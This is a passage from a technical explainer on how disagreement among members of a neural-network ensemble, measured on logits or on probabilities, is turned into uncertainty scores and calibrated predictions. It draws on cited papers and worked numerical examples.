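where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector. Scaling increases the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. Replacing a familiar image with an unfamiliar one of similar length changes only the second factor, which can easily shrink. Kang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for deep ReLU networks, with the length of the inputs limited to 1. In each layer there is a narrow direction that matters, and if the features in any layer have almost no component along it, the final output is small as well.

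The drift toward the constant has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph, blurring shrank the features, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, enlarged them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces. The effect of a corruption therefore depends on whether it resembles something the network learned to detect.

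### What happens to the individual logits

A smaller feature vector does not necessarily shrink all logits equally. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared the sorted logits of familiar and unfamiliar images in CLIP ViT-B/16, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The familiar images came from 100 ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar ones were photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The unfamiliar images had lower top logits and higher logits for the other classes, but the average logit over all classes was often similar.

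Their detection score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the top logit and each of the others. With K classes it equals

K/(K − 1) × (top logit − mean logit),

which is the top centred logit multiplied by a constant. Shifting all logits by the same amount does not affect it, so the lower score on unfamiliar images reflects a real change in the margins. Liang and colleagues also found that the logits of the least likely classes overlap considerably between familiar and unfamiliar images, and they improved the score by keeping only the highest logits.

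This is the opposite of what happens under scaling, where the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing. But that gap is between classes within one model, not between ensemble members, so it can shrink in every member while the members disagree more about which class comes first.

### Why layer normalisation puts a ceiling on the spread

One can calculate the limit that a layer normalisation just before the output layer sets on the logits. If the H features of one input, h₁, …, h_H, have mean μ and variance σ², layer normalisation computes

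u_i = (h_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each u_i by a learned constant γ_i and adds another learned constant. The squares of the u_i add up to Hσ²/(σ² + ε), which is at most H, so the vector u is never longer than √H.

Suppose that the output layer comes next. With two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of the u_i plus a constant c:

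d = Σ v_i γ_i u_i + c,

where v_i is the difference between the two classes' weights for feature i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, gives

|d − c| ≤ √H × ‖vγ‖,

where vγ is the vector with entries v_i γ_i. The right-hand side does not depend on the input. With 768 features and a vector vγ of length 0.5, the margin stays within about 13.9 of c. If every member has c = 0 and the same limit, logit diversity can never exceed 13.9, the value it would take if half the members were at each end of the range.

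If the layers below the normalisation are ordinary ReLU layers, each feature eventually follows a straight line along a ray, h_i = a_i r + g_i. If a member's slopes a_i differ, r cancels from the fraction for large r, and u_i approaches (a_i − ā) / s, where ā and s are the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. If the slopes are all equal, the differences h_i − μ no longer depend on r, and the u_i stay constant. In both cases the member's margin settles at a fixed value, so logit diversity levels off.

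The ceiling does not prevent saturation. At a margin of 13.9, the less likely class has a probability of about one in a million, so probability diversity can still be tiny if all members favour the same class. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, provides no ceiling, because after training it only shifts and multiplies the features by stored constants, so linear growth stays linear. However, Kang and colleagues found similar shrinking on corrupted images in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and neither, so the choice of normalisation seems to matter less there.

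### When logit diversity rises, stays flat or falls

Pearce and colleagues write each logit as the length of the class's weight vector, times the length of the final-layer feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between the two. They treat the bias as an extra weight, and it tends to be small in trained networks. The margin is then a product of two quantities,

d = ‖z‖ × A, where A = ‖w₁‖ cos θ₁ − ‖w₂‖ cos θ₂.

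Here z is the feature vector, w₁ and w₂ are the weight vectors of the two classes, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles to z. A expresses how much better the features match class 1 than class 2. If the members' feature vectors all have the same length, it follows that

logit diversity = ‖z‖ × standard deviation of A over the members.

On unfamiliar images, the first factor tends to fall, but the second may rise because training does less to make the members agree there. Whether logit spread grows depends on which factor changes more, as two hypothetical three-member ensembles show.

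| Ensemble and image | Margins | Logit diversity | Probability diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, familiar | 9, 10, 11 | 0.82 | 0.00005 |
| First, unfamiliar | −2, 1, 4 | 2.45 | 0.36 |
| Second, familiar | 8, 12, 16 | 3.27 | 0.0002 |
| Second, unfamiliar | −1, 0, 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The average margin falls in both ensembles, but logit diversity rises in the first and falls in the second. Probability diversity rises in both, because smaller margins bring the members back to the steep part of the softmax. The two measures therefore move in opposite directions in the second ensemble. They also do so in the synthetic plots of Heiss and colleagues, but there logit diversity rises while probability diversity falls.

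The second pattern requires a large logit spread on familiar images, which real networks can have. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, trained 256 networks of the same design on ImageNet with different random seeds and found that their logits for a single image roughly follow a normal distribution. In a smaller experiment with two dog breeds, some images far from one network's decision boundary still fell into a different class in another network because the logits differed so much. Members that agree on a familiar image may therefore differ widely in confidence.

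The table below lists the conditions and what supports each of them.

| Change in the input | Ensemble | Logit diversity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling without limit | ReLU networks with different margin slopes | Eventually rises in proportion to distance | Proof |
| Scaling without limit | ReLU networks with equal margin slopes | Eventually flat | Proof |
| Scaling without limit | ReLU layers, then layer normalisation before the output | Levels off | Derivation above |
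| Scaling without limit | Radial basis function networks | Falls to zero | Follows from the proof by Hein and colleagues |
| Stronger corruption | Image classifiers with a softmax | Falls if the features shrink faster than A spreads; otherwise flat or rising | Inference from single networks |
| Unfamiliar dataset | Small convolutional networks with a squared loss | Usually higher for scenes, about the same for house numbers | Measurement by Kobayashi and colleagues |
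| Unfamiliar dataset | Image classifiers with a softmax | Can rise or fall | Inference from single networks |

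## How is each spread turned into an uncertainty score?

With more than two classes, a detector must combine the members' disagreement about each class into a single score. Most scores measure how far the members' predictions lie from a central prediction or from each other. The distance used varies between scores and determines whether a difference between two nearly certain members counts.

Below, p_mk is the probability that member m gives to class k, z_mk is the corresponding logit, and a bar again marks an average over members. Logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

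### Scores computed from probabilities

The simplest score adds up the variances of the class probabilities:

class variance = Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_mk − p̄_k)²

Some authors, including Ulmer and Cinà, average over the classes instead of adding. With two classes, the sum is twice the square of the probability diversity. The sum is zero when all members give the same probabilities, and it reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/M when each member is certain of a different class. It depends only on absolute differences between probabilities, so 0.01 and 0.11 add as much to the score as 0.4 and 0.5, while 0.001 and 0.000001 add almost nothing.

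Several other scores use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities by their ratio:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and their order matters. If p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.999, 0.001), KL(p ‖ q) is 2.76 but KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.69. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) explain in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the divergence heavily penalises probability that the first distribution places where the second has very little, and becomes infinite if the second has none there.

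Mutual information, introduced earlier as a difference between entropies, is also the average KL divergence from the members to their mean:

MI = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, identify MI as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' distributions. Each member supplies a share 1/M of the average, so p̄_k is at least p_mk/M, the ratio p_mk/p̄_k is at most M, and no member's divergence from the average can exceed ln M. MI is the average of these divergences, so it has the same limit, which is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five. It also cannot exceed ln K, the largest possible entropy with K classes. A value of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum for two members, but not for ten members and a hundred classes. MI is highest when members are certain of different classes, and *Quantifying Aleatoric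 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) therefore describes it as a measure of conflict more than of ignorance.

Alamri and colleagues show that MI and class variance come from the same construction. Each loss function whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones has its own version of entropy. The entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy measures their disagreement. This difference gives MI for the log loss and class variance for the Brier score, which is the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label.

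Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence in MI gives a score with different behaviour:

reversed divergence = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p̄ ‖ p_m)

This score, also called reverse mutual information, has no upper limit, because a member can give almost no probability to a class that the average supports. Suppose two members favour opposite classes and each gives the other class a probability of 0.01. The score is then 1.61. If that probability falls to 0.0001, the score rises to 3.91, while MI rises only from 0.64 to 0.69.

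The reversed divergence is also related to Abe and colleagues' diversity measure, which requires the true label. Their measure is the members' average loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction. With the log loss and the true class y, this is the mean of −ln p_my over the members, plus ln p̄_y. The true class is unavailable to a detector, but if y is instead drawn from the averaged prediction, the measure's expected value is the reversed divergence.

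A third option compares every member with every other:

expected pairwise KL = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i ‖ p_j)

The pairwise score equals MI plus the reversed divergence. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, recommend it over MI on theoretical grounds. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should reflect the mismatch between a chosen model and the true one, and that MI uses the averaged prediction as a stand-in for the true model. In general, that average is not the prediction of any single model that fits the data. The pairwise score instead treats each member in turn as the possible true model.

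Both scores were tested on image classifiers, using photographs from outside the ImageNet classes (ImageNet-O) and photographs of familiar classes that classifiers often get wrong (ImageNet-A). The effect of replacing MI with the pairwise score depended on how the ensemble members were made. With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise score raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.720 on ImageNet-O and from 0.829 to 0.860 on ImageNet-A. With separately pre-trained networks, it made almost no difference on ImageNet-O (0.717 and 0.718) and lowered the AUROC on ImageNet-A from 0.890 to 0.880.

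The pairwise score has no upper limit, so a single extreme pair can dominate it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a bounded alternative that replaces the KL divergence between two members with their Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the MI of an ensemble of only those two members, so it never exceeds ln 2, or 1 with base-2 logarithms.

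### Scores computed from logits

The most direct logit score is the variance of the centred logits. If c_mk is member m's centred logit for class k, then

logit variance = (1/K) Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (c_mk − c̄_k)².

The logit diversity score has no upper limit. It equals the sum, over all pairs of classes, of the variance of the margin (the difference between the two logits), divided by K², where K is the number of classes. Every pair counts equally, and with 1,000 classes, only one of the 499,500 pairs contains the two most probable classes. The score can therefore be high even when members agree on the leading classes, because their logits differ for classes that none of them would predict.

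To avoid this, one can use only the variance of the margin z_ma − z_mb between the two classes a and b with the highest average probabilities. The two classes, and their order, must be the same for all members. If each member's margin were its own largest logit minus its second largest, margins of −8 and 16 would become 8 and 16, and the score would no longer reflect the disagreement about the class. Because the score uses only two classes, it ignores disagreement about any other class.

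Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, start from logit variance. Each of their networks outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. The aleatoric part is the average of these variances over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means. The two parts add up to the total variance of the logits, as in regression.

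To get a single number, they draw random logits with the members' average mean and the epistemic variance, convert each draw to probabilities, average these, and compute the entropy of the average. They recommend at least 100 draws. The resulting score does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For example, if all members output a mean margin of 0, the epistemic variance of the margin is zero, but the entropy is 0.69, its maximum for two classes. When the margins are far from zero, the softmax again removes most of the variance.

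Bregman information also starts from the logits. It uses the log-sum-exp function,

LSE(z) = ln Σ_k exp(z_k),

a smooth version of the maximum. For the logits 16 and 0 it is barely above 16, and for 0 and 0 it is 0.69. The score is the mean of the members' log-sum-exps minus the log-sum-exp of their mean logits:

Bregman information = (1/M) Σ_m LSE(z_m) − LSE(z̄)

The function is convex, so the score is never negative, and it has no upper limit. Adding a constant to all of one member's logits shifts both terms by the same amount, so centring the logits is unnecessary. With two classes, one can replace LSE(z) with the softplus of the margin d, ln(1 + exp(d)).

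*Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) derives this score by splitting a classifier's expected log loss into label noise, bias, and a term for how much the prediction varies between training runs. This last term is the Bregman information of the logits; for a squared loss, it would be the ordinary variance. The estimate from a finite ensemble is too low on average, but the error shrinks as members are added.

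Despite its formula, Bregman information is another average of KL divergences:

Bregman information = (1/M) Σ_m KL(softmax(z̄) ‖ p_m)

Bregman information differs from the reversed divergence only in its central prediction, which is the softmax of the average logits instead of the average of the probabilities. This centre minimises the average divergence, so Bregman information never exceeds the reversed divergence.

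### Three ensembles compared

The table gives each score for three two-member ensembles in a two-class problem. The pairs in the column headings are the members' margins.

| Score | Range for two members and two classes | Unsure members (0.5, 1.5) | Confident members, same class (8, 16) | Confident members, different classes (−8, 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class variance | 0 to 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.00000006 | 0.50 |
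| Mutual information | 0 to 0.69 | 0.024 | 0.00012 | 0.69 |
| Reversed divergence | 0 upwards | 0.025 | 0.00055 | 5.31 |
| Expected pairwise KL | 0 upwards | 0.049 | 0.00067 | 6.00 |
| Bregman information | 0 upwards | 0.024 | 0.00016 | 3.98 |
| Variance of centred logits | 0 upwards | 0.0625 | 4 | 36 |
| Variance of the margin | 0 upwards | 0.25 | 16 | 144 |

When the members are unsure, MI, the reversed divergence and Bregman information nearly coincide. For small differences between members, all three are approximately

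½ p(1 − p) × variance of the margin,

which is 0.0246 here, with p taken at the mean margin of 1. The pairwise score is about twice as large because it is the sum of two of them. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the softmax from the earlier analysis of saturation, so these scores inherit the same weakness. Class variance contains the factor squared and falls even faster.

When the members are confident and agree on the class, all five scores based on probabilities or divergences are close to zero. Compared with the unsure members, their MI is about 200 times smaller, but the variance of their margin is 64 times larger.

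Bregman information also vanishes, even though it is computed from logits, because of the shape of the softplus. The function is almost zero for large negative margins and almost equal to the margin d for large positive ones, with a bend in between. Margins of 8 and 16 both lie on the nearly straight part, so the average of their softplus values and the softplus of their mean margin are both about 12, and the slight remaining curvature makes the score only just above zero. Margins of −8 and 16 lie on opposite sides of the bend. Their softplus values average about 8, while the softplus of their mean margin of 4 is 4.02, so the score is 3.98.

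Expected pairwise KL can be rewritten to show its dependence on both kinds of spread:

expected pairwise KL = Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_mk − p̄_k)(z_mk − z̄_k)

With two classes, this is the covariance between the members' probabilities and their margins. It can't exceed probability diversity times logit diversity, and with two members it equals that product. For the margins 8 and 16, the product is 0.000168 × 4, or 0.00067, which is small despite the large logit diversity because the probabilities hardly vary.

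If the members disagree about the class, their probabilities differ, and larger logits raise some of the scores. Doubling the margins from −8 and 16 to −16 and 32 roughly doubles the reversed divergence, the pairwise score and Bregman information. Class variance and MI do not change because they have already reached their limits.

Gruber and Buettner found a matching pattern when they mapped Bregman information for several types of classifier on artificial data. The neural network's score rose in regions that were far from the training data and along the decision boundary, where repeated training runs are most likely to put an input in different classes.

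They also used Bregman information to decide which images a classifier should refuse. On severely corrupted images, a threshold that discarded about 7% of the familiar images was enough to restore the classifier's normal accuracy on the images it accepted. With the classifier's own confidence as the score, the threshold had to discard about 14%. Bregman information did better here than a single network's confidence, but the comparison did not include MI or logit variance.

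Only the direct measures of logit spread substantially distinguish a pair of members with margins of 8 and 16 from a pair with identical margins of 12. The difference matters for finding inputs where the training data did little to determine the networks' outputs, but it is irrelevant to someone who needs a prediction now, because both members give class 1 a probability above 0.999 in either case.

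### The cost of using raw logits

The variance of the margin depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all logits by a temperature T divides the margin's standard deviation by T and its variance by T², but doesn't change which class each member predicts. At T = 2, the variance of 16 in the table becomes 4, and at T = 4 it becomes 1. A variance of 4 in one ensemble and 1 in another therefore doesn't mean that the first ensemble disagrees more. It may have larger logits, for example because its members trained for longer.

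The scores also depend on when temperature scaling is applied. Heiss and colleagues distinguish two versions. The first applies the temperature to the average of the members' probabilities, which leaves the members' own predictions, and therefore all the scores, unchanged. The second applies the temperature to each member before averaging, which changes every score and can even change the class that the ensemble predicts. For example, three members with margins of −1, −1 and 5 give class 1 an average probability of 0.51. At T = 0.5 the margins become −2, −2 and 10, the average falls to 0.41, and the ensemble switches to class 2.

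Within one ensemble, a shared temperature T divides every logit variance by T², so it does not change how logit variance ranks the inputs. It can change how MI ranks them. If the unsure pair and the agreeing pair in the table are one ensemble's outputs for two inputs, MI is 0.024 for the first input and 0.00012 for the second. Dividing all logits by 8 turns the margins into 0.0625 and 0.1875 for the first input, and 1 and 2 for the second. MI is then about 0.0005 for the first and 0.018 for the second, which reverses the order. A high temperature moves the confident members back to the steep part of the softmax, where differences between their logits have a larger effect on the probabilities.

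A temperature shared by all members does not change how logit variance ranks inputs, but the ranking becomes unreliable if the members have different scales. Suppose member B's logits are exactly twice member A's for every input. The two always agree on the class and differ only in confidence. Their logit diversity is half of A's margin, so it is largest on the inputs that both members classify most confidently, which are often the most familiar ones. Margins of 8 and 16 could arise this way.

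One simple way to remove the effect of the shared scale is to set the threshold from the data. Gruber and Buettner compute their score on held-out familiar images and place the threshold at a chosen quantile, for example the value that 90% of those images stay below. The same procedure works for logit variance, and a shared temperature then has no effect on which inputs the detector flags. Another way is to divide the mean margin by the standard deviation of the margins, which cancels T. This ratio is 2 for the unsure members in the table, 3 for the confident members that agree and 0.33 for those that disagree. The agreeing pair is again the most certain of the three, because the ratio measures the members' confidence relative to their differences.

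### Variance-gated ensembles

A similar ratio, computed from probabilities, is the basis of variance-gated ensembles. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, introduced the method, and Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, extended it to training. For each class, the method computes the mean p̄_k of the members' probabilities and their standard deviation s_k, and combines them in a gate:

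Γ_k = 1 − exp(−p̄_k / (κ s_k))

The gate is close to 1 when the mean is many times larger than the standard deviation, and it falls as the members disagree more. The positive number κ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The method then multiplies each member's probabilities by the gates and rescales them to sum to one:

q_mk = p_mk Γ_k / Σ_j p_mj Γ_j

Multiplying by Γ_k is the same as adding ln Γ_k to the logit for class k. At a given input, this addition is the same for every member, so the gate does not change their logit diversity. For the unsure members with margins of 0.5 and 1.5, and κ = 1, the gates are 0.995 for class 1 and 0.869 for class 2. The members' probabilities of class 1 rise from 0.622 to 0.654 and from 0.818 to 0.837. Their margins are still one unit apart, but their probabilities are closer together.

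With two classes, the two class probabilities have the same standard deviation, so the gate always favours the class with the higher mean and makes the averaged prediction more confident. This fits the 2025 experiments, in which the gated uncertainty estimates for Monte Carlo dropout were consistently lower than the ordinary ones. Gating does not recover the logit differences that the softmax has flattened.

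Gillis and colleagues also used the gate to study a failure of last-layer ensembles, whose members share one network and differ only in their output layers. In some of their runs with 100 output layers, long training made the members' predictions almost identical, which leaves any score based on disagreement uninformative. The standard deviations were close to zero and the gates close to 1, so changing κ had no effect.

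For use after training, the method offers a separate score based on the two classes with the highest mean probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂:

γ = 1 − exp(−(p̄₁ − p̄₂) / (s₁ + s₂))

variance-gated margin uncertainty = 1 − γ p̄₁

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score lies between 0 and 1. For the three ensembles in the table, it is 0.43, 0.0002 and 1.00, so it is also close to 0 when confident members agree. The score does not measure disagreement alone. It is 0.4 when all members agree on a probability of 0.6 for the leading class.

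The main advantage Gillis and colleagues report for their score is speed. With M members and K classes, computing the means and standard deviations takes time proportional to M × K, and the score then needs only a few operations per class. Comparing all pairs of members takes time proportional to M² × K. With 100 members and 1,000 classes, they measured 0.5 microseconds per input for their score, 2.9 for MI, 176 for expected pairwise KL and 738 for the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence. With five members, a common size for deep ensembles, their score took 0.5 microseconds, MI 0.8 and expected pairwise KL 0.6, so the saving hardly matters.

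Expected pairwise KL can also be computed without quadratic time. It is the sum of MI and the reversed divergence, which each compare the members only with their mean and so take time proportional to M × K. Gillis and colleagues average only over pairs of different members. This multiplies the score by M/(M − 1), which doubles it for two members, but needs no extra pairwise comparisons. The pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such shortcut, because each pair has its own midpoint.

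The low-compute score ranked images much like the other scores when there were few classes. Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order. For deep ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, the score's rank correlation was 0.96 with MI and 0.93 with expected pairwise KL. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.53. The authors consider this intentional, since their score ignores disagreement about classes that have no chance of being predicted. They acknowledge that it may miss unfamiliar inputs that mainly affect those less likely classes.

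Gillis and colleagues trained last-layer ensembles on house numbers and tested how well their gated score detected CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD inputs. With five members, the gated score had an AUROC of 0.941, but its lead over MI and the pairwise Jensen–Shannon divergence was within the variation between training runs. With 100 members, the gated score and the Jensen–Shannon score both reached about 0.92, compared with 0.891 for expected pairwise KL. With dropout added to the ensembles, the gated score reached 0.934, about 0.02 above the three divergence scores. This lead may not come from the gate, because the gated score also includes the confidence of the averaged prediction, while the divergence scores measure only disagreement.

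Applying the gate during training, with κ learned separately for each class, had a clearer effect on accuracy. For deep ensembles of five networks, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.7% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the average variance of the members' probabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.0098. Last-layer ensembles showed no consistent gain in accuracy.

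## How can logit spread be made to count in the ensemble's prediction?

Using logit spread as a detection score does not change the ensemble's prediction. The spread affects the prediction only if the ensemble averages probabilities rather than logits and the members still differ enough after the softmax. Moving the logits further from their mean after training, or rewarding disagreement between members during training, can increase this remaining difference.

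### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

Suppose two members have margins of −5 and 15. Their average margin is 5, which the softmax turns into a probability of 0.993 for class 1. Averaging logits would give the same result if both members had a margin of 5, so it discards the spread. Averaging the members' probabilities, 0.007 and 1.000, gives 0.503. This rule keeps only the spread that remains after the softmax. Nearly all of the disagreement remains when confident members favour different classes, but almost none remains for margins of 8 and 16, where both rules give more than 0.999.

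Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to one:

softmax(z̄)_k ∝ (p_1k × p_2k × … × p_Mk)^(1/M)

A geometric mean is close to zero if any of its factors is close enough to zero, so one extreme member can override the rest. With margins of 5, 5, 5 and −30, three of the four members give class 1 a probability of 0.993. Averaging the logits gives it a probability of only 0.023, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.745. When all members favour the same class, averaging logits gives the more confident prediction, because the softmax flattens as the margin grows. For margins of 1 and 3, averaging logits gives 0.881 and averaging probabilities gives 0.842.

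*The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks* (Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2022) compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities on image classifiers. The ensembles consisted of five separately trained networks, 100 dropout samples from one network, or 100 dropout samples from each of five networks. Some networks were trained with weak regularisation, which made them overconfident, and others with strong regularisation, which made them underconfident.

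Averaging logits left accuracy about the same and raised confidence. For the dropout samples on CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 85%, and average confidence rose from 73% to 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions with similar confidence, fell from 12% to 5.4%. For five separate networks on CIFAR-10, confidence rose from 89% to 96% and the ECE from 3.0% to 7.4%. Averaging logits improved calibration only where the ensemble had been underconfident, which a temperature can also correct.

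Confidence also increased for wrong predictions. On images with heavy added noise, the average confidence of one combined ensemble rose from 51% to 95%. (The paper reports this result for handwritten digits in its abstract but for pictures of clothing in its introduction.) Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical applications.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HEDGE*, use an ensemble of five vision models to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. They combine the models' logits rather than their probabilities because saturation turns large logit differences into nearly equal probabilities, which can hide disagreement between the models.

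Saturation hides such differences, but averaging logits hides disagreement too, as the margins −5 and 15 show. Averaging logits does preserve the strength of the evidence. If all five models are more than 99.99% sure about each of two images, their average logits can still differ, so one image can be ranked above the other. The results on 1,250 clean and 1,250 distorted images fit this explanation. On the distorted images, averaging logits with equal weights gave a higher AUC, which depends only on the ranking, than averaging probabilities did (90.49% against 89.83%). But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold, was lower (78.83% against 79.83%). The pattern was the same on clean images.

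The full HEDGE system uses unequal weights and two extra rules that recover some of the information about disagreement that averaging discards. The first rule drops the high-resolution model when it contradicts at least three of the other four. The second shifts the average logit by 2.5 towards the two most distinctive models when they agree strongly with each other but the average points the other way. On distorted images, the full system reached an AUC of 90.91% and an F1 score of 80.89%, though the two rules together raised the F1 score by only 0.37 percentage points.

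### When the logits follow a normal distribution

With many members, or with samples from a Bayesian posterior, one can often describe the margins at an input by a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The averaged probability of class 1 is then approximately

p̄ ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

The square root acts like a temperature that rises with the spread at each input. To derive the formula, one replaces the softmax curve with Φ(√(π/8) d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both curves have a slope of 0.25 at zero. The average of the replacement over the normal distribution has an exact form,

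Φ(m / √(8/π + v)),

and changing Φ back into the softmax curve gives the approximation.

For a mean margin of 5, the formula gives 0.993 if the variance is 0 and 0.69 if it is 100. The two members with margins of −5 and 15 also have a mean of 5 and a variance of 100, but their averaged probability is 0.503. This is because one of the two members favours class 2, compared with only 31% of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. With few members, the mean and variance alone therefore do not determine the prediction.

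Along a ray far from the data, the mean and the standard deviation of the margins both grow in proportion to the distance r. If m = ar and √v = sr, the distance cancels, and the formula's limit is

1 / (1 + exp(−a / (s√(π/8)))),

which is less than 1 for any spread s above zero. Kristiadi and colleagues use this argument in their proof that a normal distribution over the weights limits confidence in two-class problems. A distribution over the last layer's weights is enough. If it has mean μ and its covariance matrix has the smallest eigenvalue λ, the approximate confidence far away is at most

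1 / (1 + exp(−‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))).

Greater uncertainty about the weights lowers this ceiling, but it can still be close to 1. For slopes with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.283, as in the earlier example, the formula's limit is 0.9965. The exact limit is the share of positive slopes, Φ(1/0.283), or 0.9998, and the version with Φ gives it correctly. The error comes from the final step, because the softmax curve approaches 1 more slowly than Φ, which makes the gap between the limit and 1 about 17 times too large.

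The theorem does not cover classifiers with more than two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested these, using noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000. They used a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss. Applying it to the last layer lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but confidence for MNIST was still 99.9%. A more detailed approximation over all layers lowered MNIST confidence to 55.6%.

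To remove this remaining confidence, the spread has to grow faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a zero-mean random term to each logit, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The term represents infinitely many ReLUs, spaced evenly along each input axis and multiplied by small random weights. With one positive feature x, a ReLU that switches on at c adds variance proportional to (x − c)². Integrating over c from 0 to x gives a total variance proportional to x³.

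The standard deviation then grows like r^1.5 and the mean like r, so the mean divided by the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√r. Under the same approximations, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the averaged probability tends to 1/K for each of the K classes. The table applies the two-class formula to the earlier slopes, first without and then with an added variance of 0.01r³, a value chosen for illustration.

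| Distance r | Original variance, 0.08r² | With cubic term, 0.08r² + 0.01r³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.823 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.623 |

The added variance is negligible near the data, so predictions there hardly change. However, it depends on where the input lies, not on how much the members disagree. In its basic form, it is the same in a direction where every member follows the same clear trend as in one where all their outputs are guesses.

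### JUCAL

Heiss and colleagues instead amplify the disagreement that the members already have. Their method, JUCAL (Joint Uncertainty Calibration), replaces the logits z_m of each member with

z′_m = (z̄ + c₂(z_m − z̄)) / c₁,

where z̄ is the members' mean logit vector at the input. It then applies the softmax to each z′_m and averages the probabilities. The constant c₁ is a temperature that divides all logits. The constant c₂ stretches the members' deviations from the mean if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. The same two constants apply to every input.

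Probability averaging and logit averaging are both special cases of JUCAL. With c₂ = 1, JUCAL applies temperature scaling to each member before averaging the probabilities, and if c₁ is also 1, this is ordinary probability averaging. With c₂ = 0, all members have the mean logits, so the result is logit averaging with a temperature of c₁. Values of c₂ between 0 and 1 give a compromise between the two rules, and values above 1 make disagreement count for more than it does in an ordinary ensemble.

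Stretching the logits mainly affects inputs on which the members already disagree. Suppose two members have margins of 1.9 and 2.1 at one input, and 1 and 3 at another. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the margins become 1.7 and 2.3 at the first input, and −1 and 5 at the second. The averaged probability barely changes at the first input, from 0.880 to 0.877, but falls from 0.842 to 0.631 at the second. A temperature applied to the averaged prediction could also lower the second probability to 0.631, but the same temperature would lower the first to 0.655.

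This selectivity is useful when an ensemble is underconfident in one region and overconfident in another. In the one-feature problem described earlier, the ensemble of Heiss and colleagues is overconfident far from the data and slightly overestimates the label noise near the data. A single temperature that corrects one of these errors makes the other worse. JUCAL corrects both, with c₁ below 1 and c₂ well above 1.

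JUCAL chooses the constants c₁ and c₂ by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled calibration data. The NLL is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the ensemble gives to the true class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. JUCAL first tries a coarse grid of values for the two constants, then a finer grid within 20% of the best pair. The search uses only the members' outputs and the labels, so the members don't have to be retrained. With 50 members and 112,000 calibration examples, it took 11 to 13 minutes on ordinary processors.

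### How stretching changes the limit far from the data

In the earlier example with five members, whose slopes run from 0.6 to 1.4, every member's probability for class 1 eventually approaches 1. Because the mean slope is 1, stretching changes each slope a into 1 + c₂(a − 1). The smallest slope becomes 1 − 0.4c₂, which is negative if c₂ is above 2.5, and that member's probability for class 2 then approaches 1 instead. At c₂ = 3, the slopes are −0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2.

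| Distance r | Averaged probability, c₂ = 1 | MI, c₂ = 1 | Averaged probability, c₂ = 3 | MI, c₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.008 | 0.702 | 0.065 |
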